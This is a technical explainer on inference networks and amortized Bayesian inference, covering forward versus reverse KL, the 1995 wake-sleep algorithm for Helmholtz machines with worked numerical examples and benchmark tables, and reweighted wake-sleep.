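# Wake-sleep training and self-generated queries for inference networks

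## What is an inference network, and where do its training questions come from?

An inference network is a neural network that takes an observation and returns, in a single pass, an estimate of the hidden causes behind it. It might take a patient's test results and return a probability for each of several diseases, or take a spectrum of sunlight reflected off the Earth and return a likely range for the carbon dioxide in the air. It learns from examples that each pair a question (the observation) with an answer (the causes). Questions are usually easy to collect, but answers are hard to get because nobody observes the causes directly.

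Wake-sleep training, which dates from 1995, deals with this by running a second model alongside the inference network. The second model generates imaginary causes, then observations that follow from them, and these pairs serve as training examples. The second model also learns from real data, so the examples change and may improve as training goes on. Researchers have since applied related ideas to systems that write programs and to language models that generate their own exercises. They also appear in a design called Scientist AI, which is meant to make predictions without pursuing goals.

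### Generative models and posteriors

The second model is a *generative model*: a recipe, written in probabilities, for producing data. It draws a hidden cause $z$ and then draws an observation $x$ that depends on $z$. Statisticians call $z$ a *latent variable*, because the model uses it to explain the data but the data never contain it. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, give a small example for text. Their model first picks one of $K$ clusters, then draws every word of a sentence from that cluster's own word frequencies. A collection of text holds the sentences but not the cluster numbers. In symbols the recipe is

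$$p_\theta(x, z) = p_\theta(z)\, p_\theta(x \mid z),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $p_\theta(z)$, the *prior*, gives the probability of each cause before any observation comes in.

The recipe runs from causes to observations, and people mostly want to go the other way. The probability of each cause once the observation is in hand is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule gives it:

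$$p_\theta(z \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(z)\, p_\theta(x \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} p_\theta(z')\, p_\theta(x \mid z')}.$$

Let $z=1$ mean that a patient is ill and $x=1$ that the patient tests positive for the illness. Suppose a fifth of patients are ill, so $p(z=1)=0.2$. The test is positive for 90% of ill patients, $p(x=1 \mid z=1)=0.9$, and for 10% of healthy patients, $p(x=1 \mid z=0)=0.1$. For a patient who tests positive, the numerator is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, the denominator is $0.18 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$, and the posterior probability of illness is about 0.69.

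The denominator is hard to compute because it sums over every cause that could have produced $x$. Thirty yes-or-no causes can combine in over a billion ways, and the sum needs a term for each. When $z$ is a list of continuous numbers, the sum becomes an integral. Kim and colleagues note that for models built from neural networks, this integral generally can't be computed exactly, even in fairly simple cases.

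### Paying for inference once

One can approximate the posterior separately for each new observation $x$. The classical method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves through the possible causes and collects samples in proportion to their posterior probability. This works, but the computation must be repeated for each $x$. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives the example of NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 satellite, which takes about a million measurements of light spectra per day. Estimating carbon dioxide from each one requires a new posterior calculation through a physics model.

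*Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines *amortized inference* broadly, as any use of earlier solutions or precomputation to solve later inference problems faster. The precomputation usually consists of training an inference network $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ with weights $\phi$. Once the network is trained, "an inference query can be solved with a single function application" (*Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, 2022). A *query* is the input given to the network, which so far has been an observation $x$.

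Inference networks can save a lot of time once trained. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues say that closely related networks, which output point estimates, take minutes to hours to train and then typically give at least a hundredfold speedup. In one case they cite, such networks took three minutes on one graphics processor to produce medians and 95% intervals for over 2,000 ocean regions from a million temperature readings. In *BayesFlow*, which presents a software framework for this kind of work, Radev (2023) puts the typical time per answer at well below one second.

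Inference networks trade some accuracy for speed. One network has to handle every possible $x$, and if it was trained on too few examples or isn't flexible enough, its output will differ from the best available approximation. This shortfall is called the *amortization gap*.

### Forward and reverse KL

To train $q_\phi$ one needs a measure of how far its output lies from the posterior. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Writing $p$ for the posterior and $q$ for the network's output, both at the same $x$:

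$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_z p(z \mid x) \log \frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z \mid x) \log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{p(z \mid x)}.$$

The forward and reverse versions are both zero exactly when the two distributions agree. But they penalize different mistakes, because the forward version averages over causes that are likely under the posterior and the reverse version over causes that are likely under the network.

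Suppose the posterior splits evenly between two causes and the network puts all its probability on the first. The forward KL is infinite because the network gives zero probability to a cause that has half the posterior probability. The reverse KL is only 1 bit because the second cause has zero weight in the sum. If instead the posterior puts all its probability on the first cause and the network splits evenly, the forward KL is 1 bit and the reverse KL is infinite. Forward KL therefore penalises leaving out a plausible cause, while reverse KL penalises including an implausible one.

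The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when the network can't match the posterior's shape. Suppose the posterior has two equal bell-shaped peaks, at −3 and +3, each with variance 1, and the network can only output a single bell curve. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works out the general case. The best curve under forward KL has the same mean and variance as the posterior, here 0 and 10, so it spans both peaks and is highest in the valley between them. Under reverse KL, the best curve fits one peak and misses the other.

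Experiments on trained networks support this, at least in low dimensions. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) compares forward and reverse KL on data that come from several clusters. The cluster labels are arbitrary, so several answers are equally good. Networks trained with forward KL captured several of them, while networks trained with reverse KL captured only one. Without a more flexible output, the forward-trained networks badly overestimated the variance. Adding one helped them a lot but helped the reverse-trained networks only marginally. Forward KL therefore tends to give answers that are too vague, while reverse KL tends to give overconfident ones. Vagueness looks like the better failure for anyone who needs to know which explanations are still open, although an answer can be too vague to be useful.

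### Three places to find training questions

The obvious source of training questions is real observations, which *variational autoencoders* use to train a generative model and an inference network together. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) notes that once the network has learned its function, one simply passes new data points through it. Because a real $x$ comes without its $z$, the common workaround is to sample causes from the network and score them with the generative model. This gives the reverse KL and avoids computing the posterior's denominator, which is the same for every $z$ and so doesn't affect which samples score best. It requires a formula for $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ that one can evaluate, which many scientific simulators lack. Using the forward KL on real observations is harder because it requires samples from the posterior, which nobody can compute. The usual substitute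 is to reweight the network's own samples, but *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (McNamara, Loper and Regier, 2025) points out that this gives biased training signals.

Scientists who trust their model can use a fixed simulator instead. For example, they might write a model of an epidemic, run it many times with different settings, and train the network to recover the settings from the output. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) divides the work into a training stage, which uses only simulated data, and an inference stage, which applies the network to real measurements.

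Wake-sleep training, devised for a network called the Helmholtz machine, also uses simulated pairs, but it draws them from a generative model that is still being learned. Such a pair is called a *fantasy*, or dream. Real data shape $\theta$, the current $\theta$ generates the fantasies, and the fantasies train $\phi$. In pure wake-sleep, real data therefore affect the inference network's weights only through the generative model. Each time $\theta$ changes, the questions and their correct answers change too. McNamara and colleagues note that some simulator-based methods also change the simulated data during training, by adjusting the prior. In those methods, however, the scientist supplies the mechanism that turns causes into observations, whereas a wake-sleep model has to learn it.

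### A question that comes with its answer

Why train on made-up data at all, when real data are available? Because of the order of the draws. One can split the joint probability in two ways:

$$p_\theta(z)\, p_\theta(x \mid z) = p_\theta(x, z) = p_\theta(x)\, p_\theta(z \mid x).$$

The left side describes how the model produces a fantasy by sampling a cause $z$ and then an observation $x$, both of which take little computation. The right side describes what a trainer would like to do, which is to pick a question $x$ and then draw an answer from its exact posterior, but that draw is intractable. Because the two sides are equal, pairs produced either way have the same distribution. The $x$ of a fantasy can therefore serve as a question, and its $z$ is a sample from the model's exact posterior for that question, obtained without applying Bayes' rule.

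The illness example shows this with counts. Draw 1,000 fantasies from the model. On average they fall out as follows:

| | Test positive ($x=1$) | Test negative ($x=0$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill ($z=1$) | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Healthy ($z=0$) | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Training on these pairs adjusts the network to maximize the average of $\log q_\phi(z \mid x)$. Let $r$ be the probability of illness that the network outputs for a positive test. The 260 positive fantasies contribute $180 \log r + 80 \log(1-r)$, whose slope is zero when $180/r = 80/(1-r)$. The solution is $r = 180/260 \approx 0.69$, which matches the posterior from Bayes' rule. For a negative test, the network learns $20/740 \approx 0.03$, which is also the posterior.

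No single fantasy contains the number 0.69. Each one holds a yes or a no, and 80 of the 260 positive cases carry the less likely answer. These 80 aren't labelling errors, because the network needs them to learn how uncertain the answer is. If every positive fantasy came with its most probable cause, the network would learn to output 1 instead of 0.69. In richer problems, two fantasies may never share the same $x$, so the network has to pool what it learns from similar ones.

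The fitting rule in the example is forward KL minimisation in disguise. Averaged over the model's own observations, the forward KL is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(z \mid x) \,\|\, q_\phi(z \mid x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x,z)}\big[\log p_\theta(z \mid x) - \log q_\phi(z \mid x)\big],$$

as Le, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow*, write it. The first term contains the unknown posterior but not $\phi$, so it drops out when one adjusts the network, and only the average of $-\log q_\phi$ over fantasies remains. Estimating the gradient of that average takes nothing but samples, and the estimate is unbiased. It doesn't even require the ability to evaluate $p_\theta(x \mid z)$.

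McNamara and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this objective. If the network outputs a distribution from a standard family such as the Gaussians, the objective has at most one minimum over possible input–output functions. They prove that gradient descent on two-layer networks gets arbitrarily close to that minimum as the width grows without bound. Comparable results for the usual reverse-KL objective guarantee only a local optimum, which may be a poor one. Their analysis holds the generative model fixed, so it applies to a fixed simulator or to wake-sleep with $\theta$ frozen, but not to wake-sleep while $\theta$ is changing.

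The network's answers are correct for the model, but the model may be wrong about the world. Suppose that only 5% of patients are actually ill, while the model still assumes 20%. A positive test then means illness with probability $0.045/0.14$, about 0.32, but the network still outputs 0.69. Training on a million more fantasies would only bring its output closer to 0.69, since they all come from the same incorrect model. Fixed simulators have this problem too. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) trains a network to decide how far one dataset should inform conclusions about another. It describes the network's output as approximating "the Bayes rule induced by the training simulator", and as valid only over the range of cases the simulator covers. Unlike a fixed simulator, a generative model in training can improve as real data correct it,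 but early on it is likely to be further from the truth than a simulator built by an expert.

### From observations to questions in language

So far the query has been an observation, and the network has always answered the same question about it. A query can also include a description of the generative model. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) give the network the observations along with a list of the pieces that make up the model's prior and its link from causes to data. One trained network can then handle models with different priors, numbers of hidden causes and amounts of data. On their benchmarks, its answers were competitive with those of methods that start afresh on each problem, and each answer took much less computation.

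Scientist AI would extend queries to ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a query pairs a context with a statement that is either true or false. The context might be a set of axioms and the statement a mathematical conjecture. A network called the Predictor returns the probability that the statement is true given the context. (The paper writes the pair as $(x, y)$, so its $x$ is the context and not an observation, as it was earlier.) The target is still a posterior, now over the truth of a vast set of statements, and the earlier catch still applies. Bengio and colleagues accept that this posterior can itself be mistaken "under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". A fantasy in this setting would be a made-up assignment of true and false to many statements, with some of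 them revealed as the context and another held back as the answer.

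## How does the wake-sleep algorithm train a Helmholtz machine?

A *Helmholtz machine* is a neural network that learns both to generate data and to infer the data's hidden causes, with a separate set of weights for each job. *The Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, 1995) describes a version that uses average values in place of random ones inside the inference network. *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) keeps the randomness and introduces a simpler training procedure. The machine is named after the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Training reduces a quantity with the same form as the Helmholtz free energy of physics, and Helmholtz held that perception relies on a generative model.

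### Two sets of weights

Every unit in the machine is either on (1) or off (0), and chance decides which. A unit adds up the states of the units that feed it, each multiplied by a weight, and then adds a constant called its bias. If the total is $a$, the unit turns on with probability

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}.$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and −2.2 gives about 0.1.

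The units are arranged in layers. The bottom layer holds the observation $x$, for example the pixels of an image, and the layers above it hold the hidden causes $z$. Downward connections, with weights $\theta$, make up the generative model. To produce a fantasy, the top units turn on or off with probabilities set by their biases alone, and then each layer sets the probabilities for the layer below. Upward connections, with weights $\phi$, make up the inference network, which the 1995 papers call the recognition network. To explain an image, the bottom layer is fixed to the image's pixels and the same process runs upwards. A second upward pass on the same image may give a different explanation, so the upward weights define a distribution $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ over explanations.

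Either set of weights would be easy to train if the other were already good. *A simple algorithm that discovers efficient perceptual codes* (Frey, Dayan and Hinton, 1997) explains this with computer graphics. A program that draws pictures from descriptions can supply examples for training a vision network, and a good vision network can supply descriptions of real pictures for training a graphics program. Wake-sleep training starts without a good version of either, so it trains a vision network on the output of a poor graphics program, then uses that network to improve the program, which Frey and colleagues call a "leap of faith".

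### The two updates

In the wake phase, the machine takes a real observation, and the inference network samples a state for every hidden unit, layer by layer. These states then serve as targets for the generative model. Take a unit $i$ with state $s_i$, and a unit $k$ in the layer above it with state $s_k$. Given all the states in the layer above, the downward weights would have turned unit $i$ on with some probability $p_i$. The wake phase changes the weight from $k$ to $i$ by

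$$\Delta\theta_{ki} = \varepsilon\, s_k\,(s_i - p_i),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small learning rate. If unit $i$ is on and the downward weights gave that a low probability, the weights from the active units above it rise. Biases follow the same rule with $s_k$ set to 1. The upward weights stay as they are.

In the sleep phase, the machine ignores the data. The generative model produces a fantasy, which fixes the state of every unit, and the upward weights learn to recover the hidden states that produced it. If $q_k$ is the probability that the upward weights would turn unit $k$ on, given the layer below, the change is

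$$\Delta\phi_{ik} = \varepsilon\, s_i\,(s_k - q_k).$$

Both formulas are forms of the *delta rule*, which moves a prediction towards a target in proportion to the error. The rule comes from raising the log-probability of the target. For a unit with target $s$ and probability $p = \sigma(a)$, this log-probability is $s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $a$ is $s - p$. Raising the weight from unit $k$ by a small amount raises $a$ by $s_k$ times that amount, so the slope with respect to the weight is $s_k(s - p)$.

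Every update is local, meaning it depends only on the states of the two units the connection joins and on the probability computed at the receiving unit. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, isn't local, because it updates a weight deep in the network using an error passed back through all the later layers. Wake-sleep training doesn't need to pass errors back because it samples a state for every hidden unit. Each unit then has its own target, and training splits into many small problems of predicting one unit from the adjacent layer. Hinton and colleagues thought this simplicity made the algorithm interesting as a model of the brain.

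### One cycle in numbers

The illness example needs only one hidden unit ($z$, ill or healthy) and one visible unit ($x$, the test result). The generative model starts with a 20% rate of illness, which corresponds to a bias of about −1.39 on the hidden unit. The inference network starts with a weight and bias of zero, so it gives a 50% probability of illness whatever the test result. The learning rate is 0.1.

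In the wake phase, a real patient tests positive, and the inference network samples $z=1$ (ill). The generative model gave illness a probability of 0.20, so the error is 0.8. The bias rises by 0.08, to about −1.31, which raises the model's probability of illness to about 0.213. The same step raises the probability that an ill patient tests positive from 0.900 to about 0.902.

In the sleep phase, the model produces a fantasy with $z=1$ (illness) and $x=1$ (a positive test). The inference network gave $z=1$ a probability of 0.50, so the error is 0.5, and its weight and bias each rise by 0.05. For a positive test, the weight and bias are added together, so their total rises from 0 to 0.10 and the network's probability of illness rises from 0.50 to about 0.525.

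Neither step is reliable alone. The real patient may have been healthy, and if the network had sampled $z=0$, the model's rate of illness would have fallen to about 0.197. Training relies on the average over many steps. If the generative model stayed at its starting values, repeated sleep updates would bring the network's estimate to around 0.69, the posterior probability.

Real data also correct the model through averages. Suppose the network has learned the correct probabilities of illness under the starting model, 0.69 after a positive test and 0.03 after a negative one, but only 14% of real patients test positive, as they would if 5% were ill. The network then samples $z=1$ for about 12% of real patients, below the model's 20%, so wake updates lower the model's rate of illness. Later fantasies contain fewer ill patients, and the network has to learn new probabilities from them.

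### What each phase optimises

The wake phase raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which is the log of the probability that the generative model gives to real observations. To derive the bound, start from $p_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x,z)/p_\theta(z \mid x)$, which holds for any $z$. Take logs, average over causes drawn from the inference network, and add and subtract $\log q_\phi(z \mid x)$:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x,z) - \log q_\phi(z \mid x)\big]}_{L(x)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\big).$$

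The KL term is never negative, so $L(x)$ can't exceed the log-likelihood. The free energy is $-L(x)$. *A Tutorial on Helmholtz Machines* (Kirby, 2006) gives the full algebra.

The 1995 paper measures these quantities in bits, as the length of the message needed to describe an observation. In a small example from Frey and colleagues, a model with one hidden unit produces a certain two-pixel image with probability 1/8, so an ideal code for the image takes 3 bits. The image has two equally likely explanations, and describing the image together with either one takes 4 bits. An inference network that always picks the same explanation therefore has a free energy of 4 bits, and the extra bit is its reverse KL from the posterior. If the network picks each explanation half the time, the term $-\log q_\phi$ contributes one bit to the bound, and the free energy falls to 3 bits. The network should therefore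 learn the whole posterior, not just the single explanation with the shortest description.

On average, wake updates exactly follow the gradient of this bound, $L(x)$, with respect to $\theta$. They leave $\phi$ unchanged, so only $\log p_\theta(x,z)$ matters, and that is a sum with one term per unit. The delta rule gives the gradient of each term for one sampled explanation, and averaging over samples from the network gives the gradient of $L(x)$.

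The sleep phase is different. For a given generative model, raising the bound on real data would require $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x))\big].$$

Training on fantasies instead minimises the forward KL, averaged over the model's own observations. The two objectives differ in where the observations come from and in the direction of the divergence. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged both differences in 1995, the one in direction in a note at the end of the paper. The difference in observations should shrink during training if the model learns well, because its fantasies come to resemble the data. Frey and colleagues consider the difference in direction more serious. Neither matters in the end if the network can match every posterior exactly, since both objectives are then zero.

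The two directions of KL often give similar training signals for a single unit. If the network outputs 0.5 and the model's probability is 0.6, the slopes with respect to the unit's total input are 0.101 for reverse KL and 0.100 for forward KL. If the model's probability is 0.999, the slopes are 1.73 and 0.50. Frey and colleagues report from extensive simulations that sleep updates almost always lower the free energy as long as the weights stay small, which keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1.

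Dayan and Hinton tried using the correct slope for the upward weights in *Varieties of Helmholtz Machine*. Their method, taken from reinforcement learning, adjusts both sets of weights on real data and needs no sleep phase. But its updates aren't local, because changing an upward weight near the bottom alters the states sampled in every layer above. The update therefore needs a single score that sums up what happened in all of those layers. This score is very noisy, and Dayan and Hinton expected learning to become very slow in large networks. Later researchers went back to real data by reweighting the network's samples.

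### Why no single objective goes down

The wake and sleep updates are not, in general, the slopes of a single function that falls in both phases. A single hidden unit with no connection to the data is a counterexample. Suppose the generative model turns it on with probability $p = \sigma(a)$ and the inference network with probability $q = \sigma(b)$. Wake updates change $a$ at an average rate proportional to $q - p$, and sleep updates change $b$ at a rate proportional to $p - q$. If both rates were slopes of one smooth function, the derivative of the first rate with respect to $b$ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to $a$, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. These derivatives are $q(1-q)$ and $p(1-p)$, which are equal only when $p = q$ or $p = 1 - q$.

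Training still works in this tiny case because $p$ and $q$ move towards each other. But without a shared objective, we can't use the usual argument for convergence, which is that each step lowers one quantity that can't fall forever. Training may still converge in other cases, but any proof needs other assumptions.

### Explaining away

The mismatch is most harmful when the inference network can't represent the posterior. In a Helmholtz machine, the units within a hidden layer turn on or off independently given the layer below. A layer of $n$ units therefore needs only $n$ probabilities, while an unrestricted distribution over their joint states would need $2^n - 1$. But causes that were independent beforehand often become dependent in the posterior. In what statisticians call *explaining away*, seeing an effect that either of two causes can produce makes both causes more likely, and then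 learning that one occurred makes the other less likely.

Lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, give the example of a house that jumps because either a truck hit it or there was an earthquake. Both causes are rare, so the posterior probability is almost one half for a truck alone, almost one half for an earthquake alone, and about one in ten thousand each for both and for neither. Half of the fantasies with a jumping house include a truck and the other half an earthquake, so sleep training makes each recognition unit turn on with probability 0.5. Since the units act independently, the recognition network then gives a quarter of its probability to each of the four combinations, and half of its samples are explanations that are almost impossible under the generative model.

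Reverse KL would favour a network that always names the truck, which makes the bound about 1 bit worse than the true posterior would. The averaged answer makes it more than 5 bits worse. If the network began by always naming the truck, sleep training would therefore worsen the bound on real jumping houses by over 4 bits. The averaged answer also harms the generative model, because a quarter of the wake-phase samples would train it to generate jumping houses without a cause.

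However, the averaged network gives the right probability of an earthquake, one half, while the network that always infers the truck is badly wrong. Minimizing forward KL gets each unit's probability right but loses the dependence between units. This is acceptable if one needs the probability of each cause, but not if one needs a coherent explanation of what happened.

Dayan and Hinton describe how to represent such connections with a "dangling" unit, which has no downward connection to the data. When the effect is present, this unit turns on half the time. The units for the two causes respond to it in opposite ways, so exactly one of them turns on. The ordinary sleep rule can train the dangling unit, but a network with many competing causes might need an unreasonably large number of such units.

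Hinton and colleagues had a different reason for thinking that independent units were "not a fatal flaw". In the equation for the bound, the gap between the log-likelihood and $L(x)$ is the reverse KL between the network and the posterior. Wake updates raise $L(x)$ by changing the generative model, so when two models explain the data equally well, the updates move towards the one whose posterior is closer to what the network can represent. Adapting the generative model to the inference network's limits in this way makes inference more accurate, but it may also pull the model away from real structure in the world, such as competing causes.

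### The first tests

Hinton and colleagues first tried the algorithm on images whose hidden causes they knew. A program chose vertical or horizontal bars, then independently included or left out each bar of that orientation in a 4×4 image. The machine had 16 visible units, 8 units in the first hidden layer and 1 at the top, and they trained it on two million random examples. After training, the distribution of its fantasies diverged from the true distribution by only 0.10 bits. The gap between the inference network and the posterior was only 0.08 bits, which fits their claim that the wake phase finds models whose causes are nearly independent given the data.

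They had helped the machine, however, by allowing only positive downward weights to the pixels. Without this restriction, the algorithm still found the right distribution, but in a much more complicated form that needed more units in the second hidden layer. Frey and colleagues found a larger effect with noisy 16×16 images of bars. With positive weights, suitable starting biases and different learning rates for different layers, their machine reached the best possible free energy of 170 bits and recovered the bars and their orientation. Without these aids, its free energy was still 190 bits after five million iterations, and it hadn't separated horizontal from vertical bars. Wake-sleep training could recover the true causes in both problems, but it relied on hints about what they looked like.

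The second test in 1995 used handwritten digits, reduced to 8×8 black-and-white images. Hinton and colleagues trained a separate machine for each digit on 700 examples and classified a new image by finding which machine described it in the fewest bits. The error rate was 4.8%, compared with 6.7% for a method that copies the label of the most similar training image and at least 5.6% for a standard network trained with labels, even though the researchers had tuned that network on the test images. The ten machines needed an average of 33.8 bits to describe a new image, including the bits that identify the machine used. One larger machine trained on all the digits needed 37.3 bits, and a code that uses only how often each pixel is on needed 59.0.

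*Does the Wake-sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?* (Frey, Hinton and Dayan, 1996) made a broader comparison, testing the Helmholtz machine against six other methods on seven datasets. A density estimator assigns a probability to every possible observation. A good one assigns high probability to new data, which can therefore be given a short code. Five datasets came from artificial models with 100 visible units, each with 10,000 examples for training, 10,000 for choosing among network sizes and 80,000 for testing. The other two were the digit images and pairs of digits placed side by side.

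Two of the other methods, a file-compression program and the pixel-frequency code, did much worse than the Helmholtz machine everywhere. The remaining four were more competitive. *Gibbs sampling* and the *mean field method* train the same kind of generative model but work out the hidden causes afresh for each observation. Gibbs sampling does this by repeated random sampling, and the mean field method does it by fitting an independent probability to each unit. A *mixture model* assumes that each observation comes from a single cluster. A *fully visible network* has no hidden causes and predicts each pixel from the pixels before it in a fixed order. The table gives bits per test example, with training time in brackets, rounded to whole hours. The limit is the approximate entropy of the source, where known.

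| Dataset | Limit | Helmholtz machine | Mean field | Gibbs sampling | Mixture model | Fully visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clusters | 36.5 | 42.7 (8) | 42.2 (68) | 44.1 (131) | 36.7 (0) | 50.9 (0) |
| Layered network, one hidden layer | 63.5 | 65.2 (3) | 64.7 (80) | 63.9 (240) | 74.0 (0) | 67.8 (0) |
| Layered network, four hidden layers | unknown | 58.5 (4) | 58.4 (68) | 58.1 (251) | 62.6 (1) | 60.6 (0) |
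| Network with two-way connections | 19.2 | 19.4 (2) | 19.3 (75) | 26.1 (195) | 19.3 (1) | 19.8 (0) |
| Ten independent two-way networks | 36.8 | 38.6 (4) | 38.7 (89) | 40.3 (145) | 49.6 (1) | 38.2 (0) |
| Single digits | unknown | 39.1 (2) | 39.5 (38) | not run | 37.5 (0) | 35.9 (0) |
| Digit pairs | unknown | 80.4 (7) | 80.7 (104) | not run | 92.7 (1) | 72.9 (0) |

The comparison with the mean field method is the strongest evidence for using an inference network. The Helmholtz machine got nearly the same results but trained roughly ten times faster, because it learned inference once instead of repeating it for each image. It was also far faster than Gibbs sampling, which did slightly better on the two layered networks and worse on the other three artificial datasets.

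The Helmholtz machine had mixed results against simpler models. It handled digit pairs better than the mixture model, which would need a separate cluster for each combination of two digit shapes. The mixture model needed 37.5 bits for one digit and 92.7 for two, while the number of bits the Helmholtz machine needed roughly doubled. On the 20-cluster data, the mixture model came close to the limit and the Helmholtz machine needed 6 bits more. Frey and colleagues say that it failed to learn that only one cause is active at a time. The inference network treats its units as independent, which is an obvious possible explanation because the causes compete. It may not be the whole explanation, since Gibbs sampling doesn't assume independence and did even worse.

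The comparison in the table slightly favours the simpler models because the Helmholtz machine's scores are free energies, which can overstate the true code length, while the scores for the mixture model and the fully visible network are exact. Even so, the fully visible network clearly scored best on real digits, and it trained in minutes. Frey and colleagues said that, if asked to put their "research biases aside", they would start any new density-estimation problem with the fully visible network and the mixture model, and would turn to the Helmholtz machine or the mean field method only in the hope of finding further structure.

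## How does reweighted wake-sleep train the inference network on real data as well?

In pure wake-sleep, the inference network infers explanations for real observations but is never trained on them. *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Bornschein and Bengio, 2014) trains it on real observations too. The network samples several explanations for each observation, and the generative model helps determine their weights. The weighted samples then stand in for samples from the posterior. They are only approximate, whereas a fantasy comes with the exact explanation that generated it but is not a real observation. Which works better for training depends on the problem.

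### The algorithm line by line

A training step takes a real observation $x$ and proceeds as follows.

1. Sample $K$ explanations $z_1, \dots, z_K$ from the inference network. These samples are the *particles*.
2. For each particle, compute $q_\phi(z_k \mid x)$ and $p_\theta(x, z_k)$. In a layered network both are products with one factor per unit, so this is cheap.
3. Divide one by the other to get a raw weight, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one:
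$$w_k = \frac{p_\theta(x, z_k)}{q_\phi(z_k \mid x)}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \frac{w_k}{\sum_{j} w_j}.$$
4. Update the generative model by moving $\theta$ along $\sum_k \tilde w_k \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x, z_k)$.
5. Optionally, make a *wake update* of the inference network by moving $\phi$ along $\sum_k \tilde w_k \nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(z_k \mid x)$.
6. Optionally, make a *sleep update*: draw a fantasy $(x', z')$ from the generative model and move $\phi$ along $\nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(z' \mid x')$.

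Dividing by $q_\phi$ in step 3 corrects for explanations that the network samples too often or too rarely. The numerator, $p_\theta(x, z_k)$, equals $p_\theta(x)\,p_\theta(z_k \mid x)$. The factor $p_\theta(x)$ is unknown, but it's the same for all the particles, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled. Statisticians call this procedure *self-normalised importance sampling*.

The average of the raw weights is an unbiased estimate of $p_\theta(x)$. The logarithm of that average underestimates $\log p_\theta(x)$ in expectation, by an amount that shrinks as $K$ grows. Bornschein and Bengio typically trained with $K=5$ and evaluated their finished models with $K=100{,}000$.

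With a single particle, the rescaled weight is always 1 and step 4 becomes the wake phase of the 1995 algorithm. That algorithm is therefore reweighted wake-sleep with $K=1$ and only the sleep update for the inference network. Importance sampling needs samples wherever the posterior has probability, and the forward KL divergence, which the sleep phase minimises, penalises missing any of it. This partly answers the old criticism that the sleep phase minimises the KL divergence in the wrong direction.

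### The wake update in numbers

In the earlier model, a fifth of patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Suppose a real patient tests positive and the inference network currently gives illness a probability of 0.3, while the posterior probability is 0.69.

A guess of "ill" gets the raw weight $0.18/0.3 = 0.6$, and a guess of "healthy" gets $0.08/0.7 \approx 0.114$. The wake update is the delta rule with the weighted share of "ill" guesses as its target. With two particles there are three cases. Both guesses are "ill" with probability 0.09, which gives a target of 1. Both are "healthy" with probability 0.49, which gives 0. They differ with probability 0.42, and then the target is $0.6/(0.6+0.114) = 0.84$. The expected target is $0.09 + 0.42 \times 0.84 \approx 0.44$. The same calculation for other values of $K$ gives:

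| Particles $K$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected target | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At $K=1$ there is no correction, because the expected target equals the network's own output and the average update is therefore zero. Finke and Thiéry (2019) point out in *On importance-weighted autoencoders* that this holds in general. Each individual update still raises the probability of whatever the network guessed.

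The shortfall at small $K$ comes from rescaling the weights. When both guesses are "healthy", their raw weights are 0.114, well below the average of 0.26, which indicates that the network guesses "healthy" too often. Rescaling removes this information, so the update trains the network as if "healthy" were certain.

In this example the bias slows learning but doesn't change the network's final output. While the output is below 0.69, "ill" guesses carry more weight than "healthy" ones, so for any $K$ above 1 the average update raises the output. Above 0.69 the reverse holds. At 0.69 both raw weights equal 0.26 and the bias is gone. A network that can't represent the posterior never reaches a point where the weights are all equal, so the bias can also affect its final outputs.

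The weights also help train the generative model. Plain wake-sleep with this network would, on average, train the model as if 30% of patients who test positive were ill. With reweighting and many particles, that figure approaches 69%, the probability under the model.

### Results in 2014

Bornschein and Bengio tested the two inference network updates separately and together on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a model with hidden layers of 10, 200 and 200 units. They measured the average natural-log probability of a test image, so values closer to zero are better. The model reached −93.4 with the sleep update alone, −92.8 with the wake update alone, and −91.9 with both. With neither update, it reached only −171.4.

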